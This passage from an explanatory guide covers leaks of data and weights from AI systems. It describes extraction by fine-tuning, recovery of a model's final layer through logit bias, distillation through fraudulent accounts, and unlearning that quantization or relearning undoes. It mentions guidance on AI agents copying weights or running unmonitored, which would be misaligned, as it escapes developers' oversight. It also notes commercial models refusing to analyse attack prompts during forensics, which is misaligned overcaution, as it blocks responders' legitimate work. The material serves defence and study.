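A second attack uses fine-tuning, which many providers offer through the same interface as the model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, and for some books the models reproduced 85–90% of the text.

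That headline figure needs to be read carefully because it counts any run of five matching words found across 100 attempts per excerpt. In the tests across authors, about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten. Still, fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, while its longest run from any of the 81 test books before fine-tuning was 26 words. Output filters helped a little by lowering some of Gemini's scores.

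This makes fine-tuning access one of the features for a provider to restrict during a leak. Switching to another provider may not stop widely circulated text from leaking, because the three models had memorised largely the same parts of the same books. The retailer's tickets don't have this problem, because only its own fine-tuned model was trained on them.

Neither study shows how much a company's private records would leak. Nasr and colleagues found that text with many duplicates is easier to extract, and popular books appear many times in training data, while a support ticket may appear only once. They also found that models leak more when they train on the same data repeatedly, so a company that trains on its tickets several times increases its risk. The models in both studies are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

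### Part of a model's weights in 2024

An outsider can sometimes calculate some of a model's weights from its replies. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

Before a model writes its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a large table of weights, W:

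scores = W × g(p)

Here g(p) is the list of internal numbers for prompt p, and h is the model's hidden dimension. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand, so each list of scores is long but can vary in only h independent ways. If h were 2, every list after the second would be a mixture of the first two. An attacker can collect lists until each new one is a mixture of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is then h. A standard calculation on the same lists gives W, apart from a transformation the attacker can't determine.

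Providers didn't publish full lists of scores. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The researchers could rebuild a whole list by using this feature to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token.

| Model | What the researchers recovered | Cost |
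|---|---|---|
| ada | Hidden dimension (1,024) and final layer | $1 and $4 |
| babbage | Hidden dimension (2,048) and final layer | $2 and $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Hidden dimension, withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Hidden dimension, withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 |

OpenAI had approved the tests and confirmed the dimensions. The researchers estimated that recovering the final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000, but they didn't attempt it. They saw no obvious way to recover the other layers and no immediate practical use for the final layer alone. That layer wouldn't let anyone run a copy of ChatGPT, as the complete weight file would.

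OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss ways to do this, including removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores and refusing requests that combine logit bias with probabilities. Hiding the probabilities alone isn't enough, because the researchers' best attack without them still worked, though it needed 3.7 requests per score instead of 0.25.

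Providers still differ in which token probabilities they expose. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), the GPT-5 interface gives no access to probabilities, while Google's gives them for the 20 most likely tokens. Restrictions also hurt honest customers, some of whom use logit bias to control the form of a model's answers. Probabilities also help measure memorisation, so a customer without them finds it harder to check whether its own fine-tuned model has memorised tickets.

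### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. It requires no flaw in the endpoint, because each answer can be one the provider would sell to an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models.

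| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies distilling it used resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so the release gave MiniMax a better model to copy.

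In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and to the copying of OpenAI, Google and xAI models. Their joint advisory (2026) describes software that automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one. A White House memo quoted by ASIS International refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

Anthropic responded with tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts, and with stricter checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that resellers often exploited. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. The agencies recommend similar detection and sharing.

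### Is distillation a leak at all?

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations. It says that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and that Washington is applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also saw irony in the complaints, since Anthropic trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

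The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Distillation is also not illegal, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. But the popularity of distillation doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. A provider can reasonably treat these campaigns as a leak because the copiers obtained the answers through access they weren't entitled to.

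Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power.

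The advisory is careless on at least one point. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of Anthropic's total, but a small set of good answers can be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, according to the Reuters investigation.

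### Why a limit per account fails

Anthropic's totals show why a provider can't stop a campaign like this with an ordinary request limit. Spread evenly, the exchanges come to fewer than 700 per account:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667

Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but a provider can work out how quickly a group of accounts could collect the same number of answers:

days needed = 16,000,000 ÷ (number of accounts × daily limit per account)

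| Accounts | Daily limit per account | Time to collect 16 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16,000 days (about 44 years) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 160 days |
| 24,000 | 1,000 | 16 hours |
| 24,000 | 100 | 6.7 days |
| 24,000 | 10 | 67 days |

Even if the provider limits each account to 1,000 requests a day, an attacker with 24,000 accounts could collect everything in less than a day. To make the collection take a year, the provider would have to limit each account to fewer than two requests a day, which almost no real customer would accept.

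Tight limits on each account's daily requests are more effective against a smaller network of accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day each, 500 accounts would need about a week to collect 3.4 million answers. With a limit of ten, they would need 680 days, but the service would also become useless to many honest customers.

Suspending accounts has a similar weakness. If the provider closes 1,000 accounts a day and the reseller opens 1,000 more, the network's capacity stays the same. Suspension works better when accounts are harder to open, which is why Anthropic's stricter checks matter.

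A better limit would apply to groups of linked accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Suppose a provider used such clues to sort the 24,000 accounts into 40 groups and allowed each group 5,000 requests a day. The network could then collect only 200,000 answers a day, so it would need 80 days instead of 16 hours to collect the same number, giving the provider time to investigate and close whole groups.

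Linking the accounts correctly is difficult. Carlini and colleagues point out that defending against one attacker with many accounts requires the provider to pool information about all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk. Resellers also mix real customers' requests with those meant to copy the model, so a limit on the linked accounts affects both.

The US agencies suggest subtly changing the replies to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. This could work where blocking fails, because a copier who doesn't notice has no reason to change accounts. But the agencies also say that the companies doing the copying check answer quality to detect such measures. If the provider suspects the wrong account, an honest customer could get worse answers without knowing why.

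## When the weights hold leaked data or are themselves stolen

The retailer whose chatbot gave out a stranger's phone number can stop the leak by switching back to the model from before the fine-tuning. It then has to decide what to do with the fine-tuned model, which still has the old support tickets in its weights even if the company deletes them from its files. The options differ mainly in the preparation they require before a leak.

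| Method | What the company needs | Main cost | Is the data gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | A version saved before the data went in | Everything the model learned since | Yes |
| Delete an add-on | An add-on kept apart from the original weights | Everything the add-on learned | Yes, if the original model never had the data |
| Retrain without the data | The training data and enough computing power | A full training run | Yes, if the team finds every copy of the data |
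| Retrain one shard | A model trained in separate shards from the start | Part of a training run, and some accuracy | Yes, on the same condition |
| Approximate unlearning | Examples of the data to remove | A short training run, and some loss of quality | Often not |

If somebody copies the weight file, none of these methods affects the copy.

### Rolling back and deleting add-ons

A company can't work backwards from a finished model to the one it would have had without a particular ticket. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which builds on all the steps before it. One ticket therefore influences every later step, and there is no efficient way to measure and subtract that influence. Rollback works only if somebody saved a copy of the model before it was trained on the ticket.

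Suppose the retailer fine-tunes every month, starting from the previous month's model, and the phone number was in a February ticket. The April model is affected even though that month's training used only April's tickets, because it builds on the February model. The retailer can go back to the January model, which is clean, and recover the three lost months of learning by training on those months' tickets again without the one that contains the number.

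The team should search each version's training files for the number instead of relying on dates, because the customer may have quoted the same details in an earlier email. It also has to retire the later versions wherever they are stored, along with any smaller model it trained on the chatbot's answers.

Many companies fine-tune without touching the original weights. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) sets out as

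W′ = W + BA

W is a table of the original weights, which stay frozen. B and A are two much smaller tables that form an add-on and hold everything the model learns from the tickets. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the add-on contains 131,072, less than 1% as many. Deleting the add-on restores the original model exactly.

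Engineers often merge the add-on into the original weights to make the model answer faster. To remove it later, the company needs a clean copy of W, either one it kept or a new download. Deleting the add-on also loses what the model learned from the harmless tickets, so a company might train several add-ons, perhaps one per region. *FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar idea to a whole language model, giving each dataset its own removable module, called an expert. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news.

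### Retraining, and the arithmetic of shards

The most dependable remedy is to retrain without the leaked data. This is fairly cheap for the retailer, which only has to repeat the fine-tuning, starting from the original model. A developer that finds leaked data in the original model's training text would have to repeat the whole training run.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a form of retraining that takes less computation, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The company divides its data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Every model answers each question, and the system combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. Each ticket influences only one model, so the company can remove it by retraining that model alone.

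Suppose the retailer has 200,000 tickets in 20 shards of 10,000. To remove one ticket, it retrains on the other 9,999 in that shard, about 5% of the full job. If it has to remove K tickets scattered at random, and does so in one batch, the expected number of tickets to retrain on is

E = N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

Here N is the total number of tickets, and the part in the outer brackets is the expected share of shards that contain at least one bad ticket.

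| Tickets to remove | Tickets to retrain on | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 5% |
| 5 | 45,239 | 23% |
| 20 | 128,283 | 64% |
| 60 | 190,726 | 95% |

With 60 bad tickets, or three per shard, sharding saves almost no retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments. Removing the 60 tickets one at a time would be much worse, because the retailer would retrain on about 600,000 tickets in total, three times the full set.

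Leaked records are often less scattered than this. If all 60 tickets came from one shop's faulty export, and the retailer had kept each shop's tickets in a single shard, the retraining needed would fall back to about 5%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to ask a company to delete.

Saving copies of the model during training shortens retraining further. The company feeds each shard to its model in R slices and saves a copy before each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy that predates the bad ticket. On average, removing one ticket then takes 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training time, so slicing saves at most a third, however many slices the company uses.

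The measured speedup was smaller than the one calculated for a single ticket, because the tests removed several records at once. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, retraining was 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. In another image test, starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the accuracy loss to about four points. This is encouraging for the retailer, which also starts from an existing model.

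All of these models were classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A chatbot built this way would have to run 20 language models for every reply, which few companies would pay for. SISA also has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help a company that discovers a leak in a model trained without it.

### How unlearned data comes back

Approximate unlearning alters the finished model with a short burst of extra training. The team prepares a forget set, here the leaked tickets, and a retain set of ordinary tickets that the chatbot should go on handling well. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

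total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still reproduces the leaked text. The retain loss is high if the model gets worse at ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two. After this training, the chatbot may answer a question about the phone number with nonsense or a refusal, but the number may still be in the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this by applying unlearning to facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining answers, so if it got them right, those answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the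 original accuracy for every method tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

An attacker may not need any of the forgotten facts to recover them. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's earlier performance. The retailer could therefore undo its own clean-up by accident when it runs next month's fine-tuning. They also found that rewording a question in simple ways, or putting five worked examples in front of it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

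Quantization is another routine step that can undo unlearning. It stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that try to protect the model's other abilities. The unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the "forgotten" knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. With one method, tested on the Harry Potter books, retention rose from 13% to 89%.

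The cause is rounding. Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ), with Δ = largest weight ÷ 2ᴺ⁻¹

N is the number of bits, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the 4-bit step is 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so the two values stay distinct. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and *QUAIL* (2026) formally explains why rounding then cancels most of them.

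### The same tests on personal data

Most of this research concerns general knowledge, and unlearning may work differently for a phone number. Deeb and Roger warn that facts learned in fine-tuning, like those in the retailer's model, may be easier to unlearn than facts from the original training. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on personal data in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned two open models until the models could recite every detail. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the details.

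Quantization alone recovered little. But several of the unlearning methods work by making the correct answer very unlikely, so the researchers looked for the least likely answer. At each position in a Canadian postcode, they considered only letters or only digits and picked the one the model ranked last. This recovered about 97% of the postcodes from one unlearned model, even though it answered direct questions about them with gibberish.

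The postcode test covered only five people, so 97% is a rough figure. Three of the methods failed on all four kinds of detail. Another, which trains the model to reply "I don't know", failed when the researchers restricted the model's output to plausible values. A fifth method did better, although a wider search still got closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. A model retrained without the data did not reveal it.

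The trick requires the model's probability for every possible character, which anyone with the weight file can see but a chatbot's users normally can't. Unlearning may therefore be an acceptable stopgap while the retailer retrains, provided the model stays behind its endpoint and outsiders can't fine-tune it. It is a poor choice for a model the company plans to give to customers or publish.

### Newer unlearning methods

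Some of the more robust recent unlearning methods rebuild the weights instead of making small changes to them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned the unwanted data and trained it to give almost exactly the same outputs as a clean model that had never seen it. The trained model relearned the data much faster than the clean model learned it. When they instead trained a model with randomly initialized weights on the same outputs, it learned the data about as slowly as the clean model.

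Their method, UNDO, therefore starts with ordinary unlearning, damages the weights with random noise and trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing. The main experiments used small models, including one with 100 million weights, so the savings may differ for large ones. The retailer would gain little from UNDO, because repeating its fine-tuning takes little computing.

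Other researchers collect the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model and then remove that part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this for biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a well-known unlearning method. But a developer has to set this up before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves knowledge into removable experts in a model that is already trained. Removing the experts still left a good deal of hazardous biology knowledge in the rest of the model, which took a further clean-up step to remove.

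*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) describes a method that makes it harder for a model to relearn what it has unlearned. The tests used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing gives about 25%. After standard unlearning, the model got 26% right, but three passes of further training raised this to 51%. In a separate test, training on just 60 examples brought the score to 63% after standard unlearning, compared with 36% after the new method, which is still above guessing.

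Unlearning results after quantization have also improved. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit model was somewhat less capable. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), unlearning survived quantization on books, but on news articles the score for remembered knowledge rose from about 19 to 29 after 4-bit quantization.

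### Testing an unlearned model

A company that relies on unlearning should attack its own model before putting it back into service. Some tests take little effort. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes quantizing the model and sampling many answers to the same question, because the forgotten answer may turn up only occasionally. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also lists membership inference, an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text.

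A relearning test needs more care, since any model will learn a phone number if trained on it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends retraining on some of the forgotten data and testing on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did. It then applies the same retraining to a reference model not originally trained on the forgotten data. If the unlearned model improves faster than the reference model, it probably still holds traces of that data.

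For the retailer, that reference model would be the original model fine-tuned on only the clean tickets. Once the retailer has built it, it may as well use that model for the chatbot and delete the unlearned one. The comparison is more useful to researchers and large developers, who can run it on small models to decide whether an unlearning method is good enough for a large model.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

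Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, and the owner can't patch that copy, revoke access to it or see what anyone asks it. Two well-known leaks began with people outside the company who had been given access.

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers, whom it said it would approve case by case. In early March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon offered the model. (A torrent lets people copy a file directly from one another's computers, so no single website can take it down.)

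On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository for downloading LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total. The takedown removed a convenient source, but the torrents didn't depend on GitHub. In June, two US senators were still demanding an explanation from Meta. They wrote that its vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

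A model from the French company Mistral leaked online in January 2024 under the name Miqu, and users began to guess where it came from. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch described it as a quantized and watermarked version of an old model.

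| | LLaMA | Mistral's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who had been given access | Approved researchers | Early-access customers |
| What leaked | The full model | A quantized copy of an old model |
| Public response | Copyright notice to GitHub | Confirmation of what it was and how it got out |
| Result | 403 repositories disabled, torrents still available | Source identified, copies still in circulation |

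Neither response took the leaked model out of circulation. Mistral's took less effort and told the public more, and the company could be relaxed because the model was old. On Miqu's download page, in a discussion titled *Might consider attribution*, most commenters treated the leak as a joke. One person objected that the model was stolen, and another asked Mensch to release the whole model, since it had already leaked.

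### Access without a copied file

In the most prominent recent cases, including the distillation campaigns, people used or imitated a model without necessarily having its weights. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview since its release and still had access. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability, and said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. If the group had access but not the weights, Anthropic could cut it off by closing the route it used, which Meta could not do once people had downloaded LLaMA.

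US agencies now consider that an AI agent might copy model weights. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers incidents in which highly capable agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. It advises developers to map and restrict the channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. A team investigating a copied file should therefore check the accounts its AI agents use as well as those of staff, contractors and customers.

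### What responders can still do after a theft

Finding the copying route comes first, because the same route may lead to the next version of the model. Storage logs can show which account read the file and where the data went. There is rarely time to interrupt the transfer. A model's approximate file size is

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the larger file takes about 19 minutes to copy and the smaller one about five. An alert that somebody reads the next morning can help to identify the thief but not to stop the copying. If the company limited the storage server's outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, the larger file would take about three hours, which gives the person on duty a reasonable chance.

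The team should replace every password and key that the thief could have reached. Some may be in configuration files stored with the weights. The weights themselves may also contain passwords, if customers typed them into support tickets and the model memorised them.

Takedown requests are worth sending quickly to any website that hosts the model, because making it harder to find matters most in the first few days, before many people have copied it. But the person who posted it can object. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, so the owner might lose.

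To send those requests, the company has to recognise copies of its model. A file's hash will match an exact copy but not a quantized one, since rounding changes most of the numbers. Watermarks can help, and if each customer receives a differently marked copy, the mark also identifies the source of the leak. In the Miqu discussion, people wondered whether quantization had removed the watermark, so a company should test whether its own marks survive quantization. The retailer could also add a few invented tickets to its data before training. If an unknown model can complete one of those tickets word for word, it was probably built from the retailer's model.

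The company should assume that none of its server-side safeguards, such as output filters, request limits and account suspensions, apply to the stolen copy. A thief can also use further training to weaken any refusals built into the weights. The filter the retailer added for one phone number does not stop the thief, who can try the extraction methods described earlier for months without triggering an alarm. Unlearning may not have removed much of the data either. The retailer should treat every ticket in the training data as exposed, including those that never appeared in a chatbot reply.

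### Legal orders to delete a model

Regulators can sometimes order a company to destroy a model trained on data it had no right to use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in 2021 with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures.

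In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by requiring the company to tell third parties to delete images from its face-recognition system and anything they had developed from those images.

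These cases concerned companies that misused data, so a company does not face such an order merely because a thief copied its model. The retailer would be at risk if it had told customers it would use their messages only to reply to them, and then trained a chatbot on those messages. If ordered to destroy the model, it also could not offer approximate unlearning instead. The main weakness of such an order is that it binds only the companies it names, so it would not stop an anonymous person from sharing the weights by torrent.

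Under European law, the weights themselves may also be personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments take into account all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

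According to the opinion, regulators can also fine a company that developed a model unlawfully, restrict the model's use or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed data. If that is not possible, they may order it to erase the whole training set or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper that July, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, which don't identify anyone, so merely storing the model does not count as processing personal data. On this view, people can exercise their privacy rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but can't demand changes to the weights. Unlawful training also wouldn't by itself make using the finished model unlawful.

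Hu and colleagues recovered most of the postcodes from models that supposedly no longer held them, which makes it hard to conclude that weights contain no personal data. Hamburg is right that nobody can open a weight file and find a row with a customer's name and number, but the Board's tests fit this evidence better because they depend on what somebody can extract from the model, whatever form the data takes inside. The retailer's fine-tuned model would very probably fail those tests because it gave a phone number to a shopper who asked about a parcel. If a thief copied that model, the retailer would have to treat the theft as a breach of its customers' personal data as well as the loss of a trade secret.

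## Working out what leaked and whom to tell

Once a leak has stopped, the company has to work out who received which information so it can warn the right people. Privacy law may also give it only three days to send a regulator an approximate number of people affected. In a malware case, investigators look for evidence on disks and in system logs. After most leaks from an AI system, they need a record of what each person asked and what the assistant gave them. Without that record, the company may have to report that hundreds of people's data leaked when the true figure was five.

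### Which records help

Investigators often start with a disk image, an exact copy of a computer's drive. In the payroll case, an image of the employee's laptop might include the answer she saw, if her browser had saved the page, but it wouldn't show who else had asked about pay. An image of the search server would contain the payroll entries, but that would prove only that somebody could have found them. Searching for traces of malware wouldn't help, because there was none. Disk images and storage logs are much more useful when someone copied files directly, as with stolen weights.

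For a leak through the assistant's answers, the team needs these records:

| Record | What the team can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Requester's identity | Who asked, and what they were entitled to see |
| Prompt | Whether they were looking for the information or came across it |
| Retrieved passages | Which chunks the software gave the model |
| Raw output | What the model wrote, before any filter changed it |
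| Tool calls | Whether the assistant sent anything elsewhere, such as in an email |
| Memory changes | Whether the assistant saved the information for later conversations |
| Versions of the index, model and instructions | What the system contained and how it was set up at the time |

Published logging lists cover most but not all of this. Meghnagi and colleagues set a minimum for logging that consists of prompts, outputs, tool calls, identity and the queries sent to the retrieval system. The queries show what the software searched for, but the team would still have to guess which passages it retrieved. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends recording which documents the software retrieved, along with the versions of the model and its instructions. Neither list includes memory changes or the version of the index.

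Raw output can also overstate a leak, because a filter may have blocked an answer before anyone saw it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) suggests recording content filters as well as prompts and tool use, which would show whether that happened. The retrieval log can miss a leak, because it has no entry for an answer that came from the cache, such as one that told an employee about a colleague's bonus.

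One question can leave entries in logs kept by several systems. To connect them, the software should give each question an identifier and attach it to every search, tool call and answer that results. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend using a tracing standard such as OpenTelemetry for this, especially where several agents pass work to one another. Without a shared identifier, the team has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when many people are using the assistant at once.

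### Logs that are themselves a privacy risk

A full log of prompts and answers is a large store of confidential information. After the payroll leak, it also contains the leaked bonus, so it belongs on the list of copies to clean up. Meghnagi and colleagues advise treating such logs as sensitive archives, with strict access controls, a limit on how long they are kept, and masking where possible.

If full prompts are too sensitive to keep, the Isle of Man centre suggests storing a redacted version, or a hash with the time, user and model. Both options limit an investigation. A hash can confirm that somebody sent a prompt the team already has, but it can't reveal the wording of an unknown one. Redaction usually removes names, which the team needs to count the people affected.

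A better compromise is to log the key of each retrieved chunk. The key contains no sensitive details such as salaries, so the log does much less harm if it leaks, but anyone with a copy of the index can use the key to look up the text. Once the last copy of those entries is gone, the log can't be used to work out what leaked.

A company that rents its model shouldn't rely on the provider's logs. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that OpenAI normally deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and never stores them for customers on its zero-data-retention service. Zero retention leaves less for the provider to leak, but it also means the company's own log is the only one.

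Reading thousands of logged conversations can be slow, so a team may want a language model to help sort them. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a commercial model may refuse to analyse attack prompts because its safeguards treat them as hostile. They suggest arranging access to an alternative beforehand, such as an open-weight model on an isolated system. Using an isolated system would also avoid sending the leaked salaries to another supplier.

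### Repeating the question

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend reconstructing events from logs. They advise against relying on asking the assistant the same question again, as a team without logs might do, because a malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next.

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so a tester who repeats the employee's request exactly may get a different answer. Since the leak, the indexers may also have added files, the memory store may have changed, and the provider may have updated the model. The tester may have different permissions from the employee, or may not know what she typed earlier in the conversation.

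Suppose the assistant reveals the bonus in a share p of its answers to a certain question. The chance that n repeats all fail to show it is

chance of missing the leak = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20%, ten repeats will miss the leak about 11% of the time. If p is 5%, they will miss it 60% of the time, and the team would need 59 repeats to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. The formula also assumes that nothing else about the system has changed.

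A repeat that does show the bonus proves that the assistant can leak it, but not that it did so to a particular person last Tuesday. Tests also create more copies of the leaked information, so the team should run them on a separate copy of the system, with memory and the answer cache switched off.

Searches are easier to repeat than the assistant's answers. If the company logged prompts but not the passages retrieved for them, it can run those prompts against an index snapshot from about the same date, using the same embedding model, and see which passages come back. This gives only an estimate, because the assistant may have reworded the prompts before searching and the index may have changed during the day.

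### Three ways to count the people affected

Suppose the payroll file was in the index for 30 days and its 600 employees were split across 40 chunks, 15 to a chunk. The logs from that period show that staff without payroll access asked four questions for which the software retrieved payroll chunks.

| Day | Question | Payroll chunks retrieved | People in those chunks | People in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
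| 6 | When do we get our bonuses? | 3, 12 | 30 | 0 |
| 14 | Who runs the Leeds office? | 12, 21 | 30 | 1 |
| 23 | What bonus do team leaders get? | 3, 21, 30 | 45 | 4 |
| 30 | How do bonuses work? | 12, 30 | 30 | 1 |

The company could report any of three numbers:

- **600** people had data in the index.
- **60** people were in passages that the software retrieved for someone without access. The fourth column adds up to 135, but the same four chunks keep recurring, and 4 × 15 = 60.
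- **5** people had data in an answer. The colleague whose bonus appeared on day 30 was also one of the four on day 23.

Five is the right number if employees saw only the answers. Many assistants also show the passages they used beneath the answer. If this one did, an employee could have read all 15 entries in each chunk, and the company should use 60.

Somebody should read the answers, because a search for names can miss people who are identifiable without being named. "The two team leaders in Leeds each got £4,000" names nobody, but everyone in the office would know who they were. The details also differ in sensitivity. The answer on day 14 may have given only the Leeds manager's name and job title, which are probably on the company's website.

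The number the company can defend depends on which records it kept:

| Records kept | People the company can't rule out |
|---|---|
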